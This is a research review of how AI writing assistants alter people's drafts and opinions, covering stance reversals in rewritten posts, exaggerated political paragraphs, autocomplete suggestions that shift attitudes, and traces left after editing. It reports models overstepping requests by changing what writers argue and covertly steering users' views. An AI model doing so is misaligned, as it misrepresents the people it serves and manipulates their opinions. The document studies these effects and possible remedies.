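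The scoring program also makes mistakes. It correctly sorted 82% of the human posts on feminism and 92% of those on climate change. The researchers started only with posts it had sorted correctly, so any error on a rewrite counts as a reversal. But random errors would produce reversals in both directions, and could hardly produce reversal rates of 61% one way and 0.4% the other.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the measure by telling Gemma that it supported conservative or liberal views, in seven steps from one extreme to the other. Liberal instructions raised the scores for Clinton and lowered them for Trump. The shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to political stance, but the shift under ordinary instructions could come from tone as well as stance.

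Some of the reversals are obvious without a program to confirm them. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and carried the hashtag "#climatechangehoax", and the model's version had "#ClimateAction". Another post called abortion murder, and the model's version had "#ProChoice". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate reversals, and a user would probably notice them. They suggest that reversals can happen when the model takes sarcasm or hostility literally, or replaces it with encouragement, and so removes the writer's position along with the tone.

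Human readers also rate a draft differently after a model has polished it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, and each was given an AI version as well. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. When the model started from the writer's full paragraph, ratings moved by an average of 6.0 points out of 100 if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. These averages cover 20 qualities, including clarity as well as the strength of the opinion, so they don't isolate stance. Ratings moved by more than 10 points when the model received only bullet points or a numerical rating of the writer's agreement, so supplying a complete draft reduces the distortion but doesn't remove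 it.

The studies differ on whether a typical edit makes an opinion milder or stronger, perhaps partly because they used different texts and instructions. For example, "make this more engaging" is a request for emphasis, unlike "revise this for grammar."

### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now dated. Abdulhai and colleagues used the cheaper models of three companies, and eight of the nine models in the Twitter experiment were open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Newer models might be better at following an instruction to preserve meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma 3 12B, and its few reversals on atheism went mostly in the opposite direction. But it turned nearly one in five posts against feminism into posts in favour of it.

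Using a larger model doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem. The larger version of Llama 3.1 reversed fewer anti-feminist posts than the smaller one (42% against 52%), but the larger version of Qwen3 reversed more (36% against 30%). The strongest models that Karpo and Chernodub tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also overcorrected. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

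### Whether writers catch the changes

These changes matter because writers often leave them in. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. When asked which version they would use to explain their view, they chose the AI paragraph over their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so laziness doesn't explain the choice. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better.

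This may not mean that the paragraphs were faithful, because most writers also said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and readers judged that it had done so, by 4.5 points on average across all the kinds of input. Another group of writers saw warnings about such effects before they edited and again before they chose, but the warnings made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text or preferred it. The participants were taking a paid survey, but people may read more carefully when a letter will reach their employer or their council. The result is still evidence against relying on a final read-through, especially since the warnings described general tendencies and did not point to the sentence that had changed.

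### Keeping the writer's meaning

The simplest remedy, telling the model to preserve the meaning, doesn't work reliably. The models in the Twitter experiment had such an instruction throughout. Röttger and colleagues tried a longer, 113-word instruction to keep the writer's stance on the issue. Exaggeration of people's views fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be chance.

Their second attempt did better. They trained one program to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem to readers and another to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The model then produced several candidate paragraphs, and the software picked the one whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's own. A company that adopted this method would have a more faithful but less popular product. The method cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points, but the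 share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Readers found the selected paragraphs less clear and less confident than the usual AI ones, and writers like to seem clear and confident.

This test used bullet points as the input, so the software had to predict what the writer's own paragraph would have been like. Preserving the writer's stance should be easier when polishing, because the draft already exists. A tool could score the stance of the draft and several rewrites, then offer only the rewrites that score close to the draft. If the scoring program confused style with stance, though, the tool could offer or reject the wrong rewrites.

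Another approach is to make the model change less. Karpo and Chernodub told models to make minimal edits, gave them examples and a list of 25 types of error they could correct, and submitted sentences in batches. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's edits that matched the annotators' rose from about 53% to 74%. A further refined prompt raised it to 82%, level with the best model specially trained for the task. As the batch grew from one sentence to 120, the share of sentences that Gemini left untouched rose from 34% to 51%, perhaps because the model gave each one less attention. However, models that edit less also miss more real errors and leave more clumsy phrasing in place.

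Software can also filter the edits afterwards. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method that compares several corrections of the same sentence and keeps only the edits that enough of them share. This should remove one-off rewordings, but it offers less protection against changes that a model makes nearly every time, such as those caused by a consistent bias.

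Writers can ask to see each change separately. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends having the model show the original text, the suggested revision and a reason for it side by side. The guide doesn't test this advice. The method seems most useful for light edits, because someone who asked for a full paraphrase would have to approve nearly every sentence. LinkedIn appears to have moved towards lighter editing. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a news report that the company launched a post proofreader when it dropped its post improver.

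Nobody has shown that these lighter edits preserve stance. The grammar tests use learners' essays and count how many edits match the annotators'. Like the edit ratio, that count gives a change from "should" to "could" the same weight as a harmless swap of synonyms.

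## What writers take from suggestions as they type

An inline suggestion appears while the writer is still deciding what to say, so it can influence which points go into a text as well as how they are worded. Someone who pastes a draft into a chatbot has already chosen those points.

### From one pause to the next

When the neighbour writing about the new parking rules pauses to think, the program sends the text so far to a language model, which suggests "a step in the right direction". The neighbour was about to recall some experience of the rules, perhaps a fine or a blocked driveway, but now judges the phrase instead, which takes less effort. If the phrase seems roughly right, the neighbour accepts it and perhaps changes a word. At the next pause, the text already includes praise for the rules, so the model will probably suggest a reason to like them.

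For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about how social media affects society, with an assistant set to praise or criticise social media. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed each session on screen and asked what the writer had been thinking when each suggestion appeared. One participant said of the interruption, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

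Most participants accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they had planned. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they pressed Tab without reading to the end of the sentence.

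After accepting a suggestion, writers often shortened it or added an example from their own lives, but they usually kept its framing. One participant doubted that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", but the remaining sentence is hardly more cautious.

Suggestions sometimes influenced participants even when they rejected them. Two participants disliked a suggestion and wrote counterarguments to it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Participants nevertheless felt in control because they could refuse or edit anything, though they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

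### The first large test

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions from an opinionated model change what people write and think. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused and grew to at least two sentences. The writer could accept it word by word.

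Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence, labelling each sentence as favourable to social media, critical, both or neither. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue the assistant's side, whether that side was favourable or critical. On a scale from -1 (entirely critical) to 1 (entirely favourable), the assistants moved the average post by 0.29. That is half the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual posts differ.

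Haste explains some of this. Posts written in less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those that took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But most participants did more than press Tab until they had enough text. They typed 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, accepted only 11.5% whole, and combined their own words with suggested text in the rest.

Bhat and colleagues later analysed the logs of 1,291 of these sessions to see which topics people wrote about. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the finished posts.

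Topics also carried over into words that people typed themselves. The odds that participants wrote about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high if they saw at least one suggestion on it. Some of this link must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because a model continues what the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction, for example, will get suggestions about addiction. The difference in topics between the groups doesn't have this problem, since the researchers assigned the assistants at random, but it includes suggested text that participants accepted.

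On average, participants with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from its suggestions, but they finished only about 20 seconds sooner than the control group, who took 269 seconds. Reading the suggestions seems to have used up much of the time they saved by typing less.

After writing, participants answered a survey about social media. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the experiment couldn't track how any one person's opinion changed, because Jakesch and colleagues hadn't asked for opinions beforehand. They feared that stating a view would commit participants to it. They did ask participants afterwards what they had thought before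 the task, but the assistants appeared to have influenced those answers too.

### Measuring attitudes before and after

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) filled that gap in the second of its two experiments, which together involved 2,582 people. The researchers registered both experiments in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the results.

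*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that included unrelated subjects to hide the study's purpose.

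Participants who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, on a 5-point scale where one point separates "not sure" from leaning in favour. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people working the model's viewpoint into their own writing. Repetition could also contribute, because inline suggestions recur throughout the task and fit the sentence the writer is working on, while the list appears only once.

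About 30% of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. People who refuse every suggestion are probably more likely to disagree with the assistant, since participants with opposing views accepted fewer suggestions in the 2023 experiment. That should make a shift towards the assistant's side harder to find in this group. Still, the size of their shift is less certain than the average for everyone, because these participants selected themselves by refusing.

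In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas). The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who had the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

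The difference in topics matters because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose one on which few people have entrenched views, whereas many Americans have had years to make up their minds about the death penalty.

### Awareness and warnings

Few participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of those whose opinion matched the assistant's suggestions recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. People seem more likely to see one-sided text as fair when they agree with it. In the newer experiments, about three-quarters of participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced them.

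Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant's bias if they knew about it. In the second experiment, they told some participants about it before the task and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the biased text to work.

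Showing people an assistant's values did reduce how much of its text they used. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions about social trust, security, religion and similar matters to GPT-4o, and showed its answers as a bar chart to some of their 149 participants. The AI's share of the final text was on average 20% lower for participants who saw the chart than for those who did not. Most suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so the chart may have worked by making people generally warier.

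However, the study didn't measure attitudes, and people who accept less text may be just as easily persuaded. Participants in the earlier experiment who accepted no suggestions still shifted their attitudes. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help. This would keep inline suggestions from interrupting his thinking, but none of these experiments tested whether it works.

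### Accepting a sentence and believing it

People can accept a sentence without being persuaded by it. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said they might not have framed a point as the assistant did, "but I like the way it's written". In the 2023 experiment, the assistants shifted the posts by half a standard deviation but the survey answers by only about a fifth of one. The comparison is rough, because one figure averages many sentences and the other comes from a single question, but it suggests that writers' opinions moved less toward the assistant's view than their posts did.

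Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the change in attitudes. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. They may lack a firm opinion and infer one from their own text. Or the assistant's arguments may be easier to remember when people answer the survey. The third explanation most easily covers people who read the suggestions but accepted none. Gradual persuasion by argument fits the evidence less well, since participants in the 2023 experiment already leaned towards the assistant's side in their first sentence and did not move steadily further.

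How long the change lasts depends on why it happens. If the arguments are merely fresh in the writer's mind, the effect could fade as soon as other considerations come back to mind. Both attitude studies surveyed people soon after they wrote, so neither shows whether the change lasts.

The closest long-term evidence comes from conversations in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If inline suggestions behave similarly, one writing session would have little effect on the writer's opinion after a year. But people who write with the same assistant every day would be repeatedly exposed to its leanings, and nobody has tested whether that renews or strengthens the effect. The text itself,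 such as a letter to the council about parking rules, also stays the same after the writer's opinion has drifted back.

### Assistants without a planted opinion

In all the attitude experiments, the researchers biased the assistants on purpose, which took some effort. When a participant argued firmly for one side, GPT-3 tended to continue in the same direction, even when instructed to argue the opposite. Jakesch and colleagues therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side, but only 62% of its suggestions for finishing a participant's sentence did.

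An ordinary email program has no such instruction and often extends whatever view the writer has started to express. These experiments show that inline suggestions can change attitudes, but not how much ordinary products change them. The bias in those products is probably weaker, though people use them for years.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied an assistant that had not been instructed to promote an opinion. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, whose instructions gave the topic but mentioned no culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

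Most Indian participants ignored these openings. Five of the 36 who had the assistant wrote about Christmas, almost the same proportion as the three out of 24 who wrote alone. Sushi appeared in three essays written with the assistant and in none written without it. Indian public figures made up 44% of choices with the assistant and 54% without it. With groups this small, any of these differences could be due to chance.

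The assistant had a clearer effect on how people described their choices. One participant writing alone about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A participant writing alone about biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one using the assistant praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The assisted essays contain nothing false, but they frame their subjects differently and leave out much of what an outsider wouldn't already know. Agarwal and colleagues picked these pairs to illustrate the pattern, and different people wrote the two essays in each pair.

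Their measurements also support this. They used an embedding model to score how similar the Indian and American essays were, and the average rose from 0.48 without the assistant to 0.54 with it. Indians' assisted essays moved towards Americans' unassisted ones more than Americans' assisted essays moved towards Indians' unassisted ones. The statistical test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although they come from only 118 people. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) raises the separate concern that such scores may reflect text length, but that is an unlikely explanation here because all four groups wrote essays of similar length.

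In a separate test, a program predicted each writer's country. On the leave emails, which gave people little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% without the assistant to 60% with it. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the assistant didn't significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian essays.

The Indian participants also took more from the assistant, even though its suggestions suited them less well. It supplied 53% of the characters in their essays, compared with 42% for the Americans, and they modified suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. Gao and colleagues also found that Indian participants relied more on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues' results concern only the text, because they did not ask whether participants' feelings about Diwali or biryani had changed.

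The assistant may have changed people's descriptions more than their choices because participants accepted suggestions more often late in a task. They accepted 9% of the suggestions they saw in the first third and 16% in the last third. By then, most had already named the food or festival they wanted to write about, so the model could adapt to that choice and only had the reason for liking it left to supply.

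## What remains of the model when people edit its drafts

Someone who edits a chatbot's draft starts with a text that already has an opening, an order of points and a conclusion, and contributes whatever they change.

Suppose the manager who needs a reference letter gets a draft with a paragraph on reliability, a paragraph on teamwork and a closing recommendation "without reservation". Correcting a wrong date is easy, but moving teamwork to the top means rewriting the sentences that link the paragraphs. Adding a reservation is harder still, because it has to fit into a letter that contains only praise. The draft's default stance can therefore survive even if the manager doesn't quite share it. Omissions are also easy to miss, because nothing in the text marks them. Editors may also anchor on the draft's conclusion, treating it as a starting point and adjusting it too little.

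People leave much of a draft unchanged when they edit it. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in a draft translation, while language models editing human drafts changed 87–99%.

### Personal style after editing

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested whether people can make a model's draft sound like themselves. They recruited 100 people and analysed the work of 81, leaving out anyone who didn't finish or never edited a draft. Each participant chose six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight, such as wedding vows and apologies, and made up some details for each. Participants wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, which they spent at least two minutes editing to match their own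 style.

The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author, even on different subjects. Given one of a participant's unaided texts, the model picked out that person's other one from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

On tasks where participants rated personal style as very important, editing raised the drafts' average similarity to the participants' own unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. It lowered the similarity to the model's writing from 0.73 to 0.69, so the edited texts were still closer to the model's style.

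It is hard to tell whether a change of a few hundredths is large, so the researchers also report Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples:

g = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

Here s is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and N is the total number of scores. If g is 1, the averages are one standard deviation apart. A negative value only means the second average is larger. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, cite benchmarks of 0.2 (small), 0.5 (medium), 0.8 (large) and 1.2 (very large).

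| Comparison | Hedges' g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's own style, after editing and before | 0.55 | Editing brought the text closer to the writer |
| Similarity to the model's style, after editing and before | −0.41 | Editing moved the text away from the model |
| Edited text's similarity to the writer's style and to the model's | −1.43 | The text was still closer to the model |
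| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and unaided | 1.42 | Edited texts were more alike |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and unedited drafts | −0.69 | Editing added some variety |

Participants' edits made the drafts sound more like their own writing, not just more human in general. Their edited texts resembled their own unaided writing more than other people's unaided writing. But the edited texts were even closer to other participants' edited texts (g = 1.14). Much of what participants left in place was the same for everyone.

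These results support the direction of the effect better than its exact size. A second embedding model gave the same direction for every comparison in the table, but it put the edited texts even closer to the model's style (−2.30 instead of −1.43). Participants also wrote their unaided texts for different tasks than their edited texts, which may have made the edited texts look less like their own style than they were.

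The measure also responds to habits that a writer might not value. One participant added two sentences to a draft, with a typo and no spaces after two commas, and their similarity score rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the typo and the spacing, the score fell to 0.70. This participant had left out the space after every comma in their unaided writing, so the missing spaces reflected a real habit.

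### What participants left in

Participants thought their edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured similarity. When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a draft, 20 writing alone and three using the draft unchanged.

Participants removed some well-known signs of AI writing but left most of them. The drafts contained 254 em dashes, and participants deleted 23% of them. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" were common in the drafts and almost absent from the unaided texts, but participants removed each only twice. They made the drafts less formal, though, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions.

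Baumler and colleagues reproduce two edited texts in full, and both follow the draft's order. In the wedding vows, the writer changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" but kept every promise. They also replaced both "quick wit" and "curiosity" with "love", which made the vows less specific. In the other text, an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, the writer switched to British spelling and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene". They also changed "I felt you dismissed my worries" to "I (wrongly) felt", which turns an explanation into an admission of fault but would barely affect a measure of style.

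Participants may have overlooked the model's remaining patterns, in which case a tool that highlighted typical AI phrasing could help. Or they may have noticed the patterns and not minded, which would mean the embedding model is partly measuring things that have little to do with what people mean by "sounding like me". Either way, a developer who includes the edited text in a pretraining corpus also includes the model's patterns.

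### Evidence from translation

Researchers have looked for traces of machine translation that remain after people correct it, and they call these traces "post-editese". Translation suits this question because one person can translate a text from scratch while another corrects a machine's translation of the same text. If the corrected translations differ consistently from those written from scratch, the machine's draft is a likely cause.

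*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared machine translations that people had corrected with raw machine translations and with human translations written from scratch, using three collections that covered five language directions. One measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Ratios were about 3–11% lower in raw machine translations than in human ones, and about 1–5% lower in corrected translations, so the editors had restored only some of the missing variety. The order of nouns, verbs and other word classes showed a similar pattern in most comparisons.

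Toral attributes this to priming, in which the machine's wording influences the editors' own once they have read it. The collections were not perfectly matched, though. In one, professionals corrected the machine drafts, while volunteers who may not have been professionals translated from scratch.

Other tests have had mixed results. Toral cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a program using 55 linguistic features could reliably tell corrected machine translations from human ones. *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (Volkart and Bouillon, 2022) examined press releases from the European Investment Bank. The corrected machine translations had a type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety, about 6% lower than the human translations. But the two groups came from different English originals, and the originals behind the machine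 translations were already about 4% less varied, which could explain much of the difference.

In *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell looked at how Italian students translated "there are" in a short encyclopedia text, either from scratch or by correcting a draft from the translation program DeepL. Those working from scratch chose something other than the two standard Italian phrases 43% of the time, compared with 11% for those correcting the draft. By counting how often a text used the most common phrase, Farrell could tell how the student had produced it about three-quarters of the time. The same method had identified every text in a 2018 test, but that test had only six texts. DeepL's own output had also become more varied, using the most common phrase for "there are" 90% of the time in 2018 and 50% in the later test, the same rate as the human translators. A better draft may therefore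 leave fewer traces of this kind.

Editors can also miss more errors when a draft reads more naturally. Scourneau and De Faria Pires had GPT-5 translate a British editorial about the European Union into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied, natural French. Twelve translation students then corrected one version each. They missed 49% of the errors in the plainer version and 71% in the more natural one.

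One of these errors changed the framing. In the editorial, a war had "horrified European populations", but in the more natural version it had deeply shocked "public opinion", with "European" left out. Three of the six students who edited this version didn't restore the word. They had the English original to check against, but a manager editing a chatbot's reference letter has only their own memory.

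The same experiment is some evidence against the idea that editors change words and leave structure alone. The more natural version had a type-token ratio 5.6% higher than the plainer one, and the gap was still 5.5% after editing. But the difference in how closely the sentences followed English grammar was no longer statistically significant. With six students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and French grammar limits how far translators can rearrange a sentence. Still, editors seem willing to restructure a sentence that sounds wrong. Reordering a whole argument takes more work, and translators seldom have reason to do it.

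### What professional editors achieve

Professional writers given more time can improve a model's draft considerably. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 writers with creative writing training edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most were literary fiction, and the rest included travel writing, food writing and personal essays. The writers typically spent about seven minutes on each paragraph and made 8,035 edits in total, or between seven and eight per paragraph.

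The researchers had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but the writers still found plenty of both. They also cut unnecessary explanations, fixed awkward phrasing and inconsistent tenses, and added specific details. In one paragraph, a father and daughter visit a restaurant where the chef acknowledges "our consistency without words". The writer added that they had been going there for two years, since the narrator's mother died. An editor can invent such a detail because the story is fiction, but only someone who knows the family could supply it for a real memoir.

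Expert readers preferred the drafts edited by the writers to those edited by a model, and preferred both to the unedited drafts. This shows that editing improved the paragraphs, but it may not have removed every trace of the model. The writers selected passages and rewrote them, a method that suits local changes better than reorganising a text.

The study also provides little evidence about stance, because a restaurant scene rarely expresses a position. None of its seven categories of edit concerns what a text argues, although some of the edits could affect the argument in other kinds of writing. One writer objected to the models' frequent use of "seem to" and recommended "amplified" over "seemed to amplify" unless there was real uncertainty. In a short story this is a matter of style, but in a medical report the same edit would remove a hedge, so the editor would first need to find out whether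 the doubt was justified.

### Whether the stance survives

Abdulhai and colleagues' study of essays on money and happiness comes closer to this question. The 45 people who wrote without a model served as the control group. Another 55 had access to GPT-4o mini, and the researchers divided them by how they had used it. They classed 28 as lightly influenced because these people estimated that the model had generated less than 40% of their essay and the chat logs were consistent with that estimate. The other 27 were heavy users.

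The share of essays that were neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so it could describe a rise from about 10% to 17% or from about 40% to 68%. If the statistical test compared the two shares directly, its result would be consistent with roughly 40% of essays being neutral in the control group and 60% to 70% among heavy users.

Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. They formed a tight cluster away from the control group's essays on a map made with an embedding model. The lightly influenced essays were spread out much like the control group's, and their authors gave ratings for creativity and personal voice similar to the control group's.

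Even people who used the model lightly could end up with a good deal of its wording. One person in this group drafted an essay, asked the chatbot how to make it clearer, and took the final version's opening question and several other phrases from its suggestions. The draft had said "yes — money is not needed for happiness", and the final version said that money is "not strictly necessary", though the softer wording may have been the writer's own idea.

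There are several reasons to be cautious about the increase in neutral essays:

- **Participants chose how much to use the model.** Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would also dilute any effect of heavy use.
- **Another model judged the stance.** GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral, and it may have counted a balanced tone as neutrality even when the essay reached a conclusion.
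- **The reported p-values differ.** A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Abdulhai and colleagues give 0.017 in one place and "less than 0.036" in another. Both fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither is strong evidence from groups this small.

Nor was this purely a test of editing, since some heavy users had the model write the whole essay.

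Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. This goes further than their data, because the questionnaire before the task asked about writing and AI but not about money and happiness. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. They noticed that the wording wasn't their own, but they might not have noticed an unfamiliar conclusion.

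The political-writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues recorded people's views first, but participants left most of the AI paragraphs unedited. It is therefore better evidence of how often people edit than of what remains of the model's writing after they edit it.

A direct test would be to ask people for their opinion on an issue, then randomly give each person a model-written draft that supports one side, supports the other or stays neutral. Everyone would edit their draft until it expressed their own view. If people with the same opinion still produced texts that leaned towards the drafts they had received, the differences between those texts would measure how much of the model's stance survives editing.

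## Whether the model's framing is hedged or one-sided

The evidence is mixed on whether models make other people's drafts more cautious. Asked whether the council should close Mill Street to cars, a chatbot will often list some advantages and drawbacks without taking a side. The rise in neutral essays among heavy chatbot users fits the idea that models bring this habit to mixed text, but a good deal of other evidence doesn't. Models summarising research often make its conclusions broader, and British readers found political paragraphs more extreme after a model had worked on them.

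### Neutral, hedged, impersonal or tilted

Some of the disagreement comes from using "balanced" and "cautious" for several different things. "Closing Mill Street would make it safer to walk along and would send more traffic down Station Road" is neutral but not hedged. "The council should probably close Mill Street" is hedged but takes a side. "The closure of Mill Street is a necessity" is impersonal but very firm.

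Directional bias, a tilt to one side, is different again because it only shows up across many texts. Suppose a model edits a hundred letters, half for the closure and half against, and both halves come out somewhat friendlier to the closure. The edits would show directional bias even if every letter were still full of "may" and "perhaps".

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines an answer on a controversial topic as neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side approves. This test doesn't depend on wording, so a text that gives only one side's reasons would fail even if it hedged every sentence.

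This standard is for answers to questions. A resident who wants the street closed isn't trying to write a letter that opponents would approve of, so a model that made the letter neutral would distort it.

### Developers' rules on contested topics

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, the 2024 announcement of the first version, lists defaults that include assuming an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind. OpenAI planned to give the document to the people who help with preference tuning. Raters who have read that answers should be objective will tend to prefer balanced ones, so tuning on their preferences could make the model's answers more balanced.

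The rules never required models to hedge on every question. In a version from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to give context without taking a stance on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that slavery is wrong. It also warned against "false neutrality", giving the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, to which the right answer was simply yes. If a user asked for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model was supposed to write it without adding the case for taller buildings.

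On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the spec reorganised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces an example in which a self-described committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the approved answer reports what both supporters and critics think of it.

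Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, though Anthropic adds that this does not justify false balance.

### The same rules applied to someone's draft

Anthropic's constitution also says that a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would be reading too much into the request. By that standard, many of the edits to the self-driving car essays went too far.

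OpenAI's value of faithfulness supports much the same conclusion. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that the model should work out what people want rather than obey them literally. It should use judgement where its understanding is incomplete, but make its assumptions visible so that the user can correct them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI considers a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. By this standard, the model could tell the parent writing about the cancelled bus that the second paragraph sounds harsh, but it would have to mention any softening it did.

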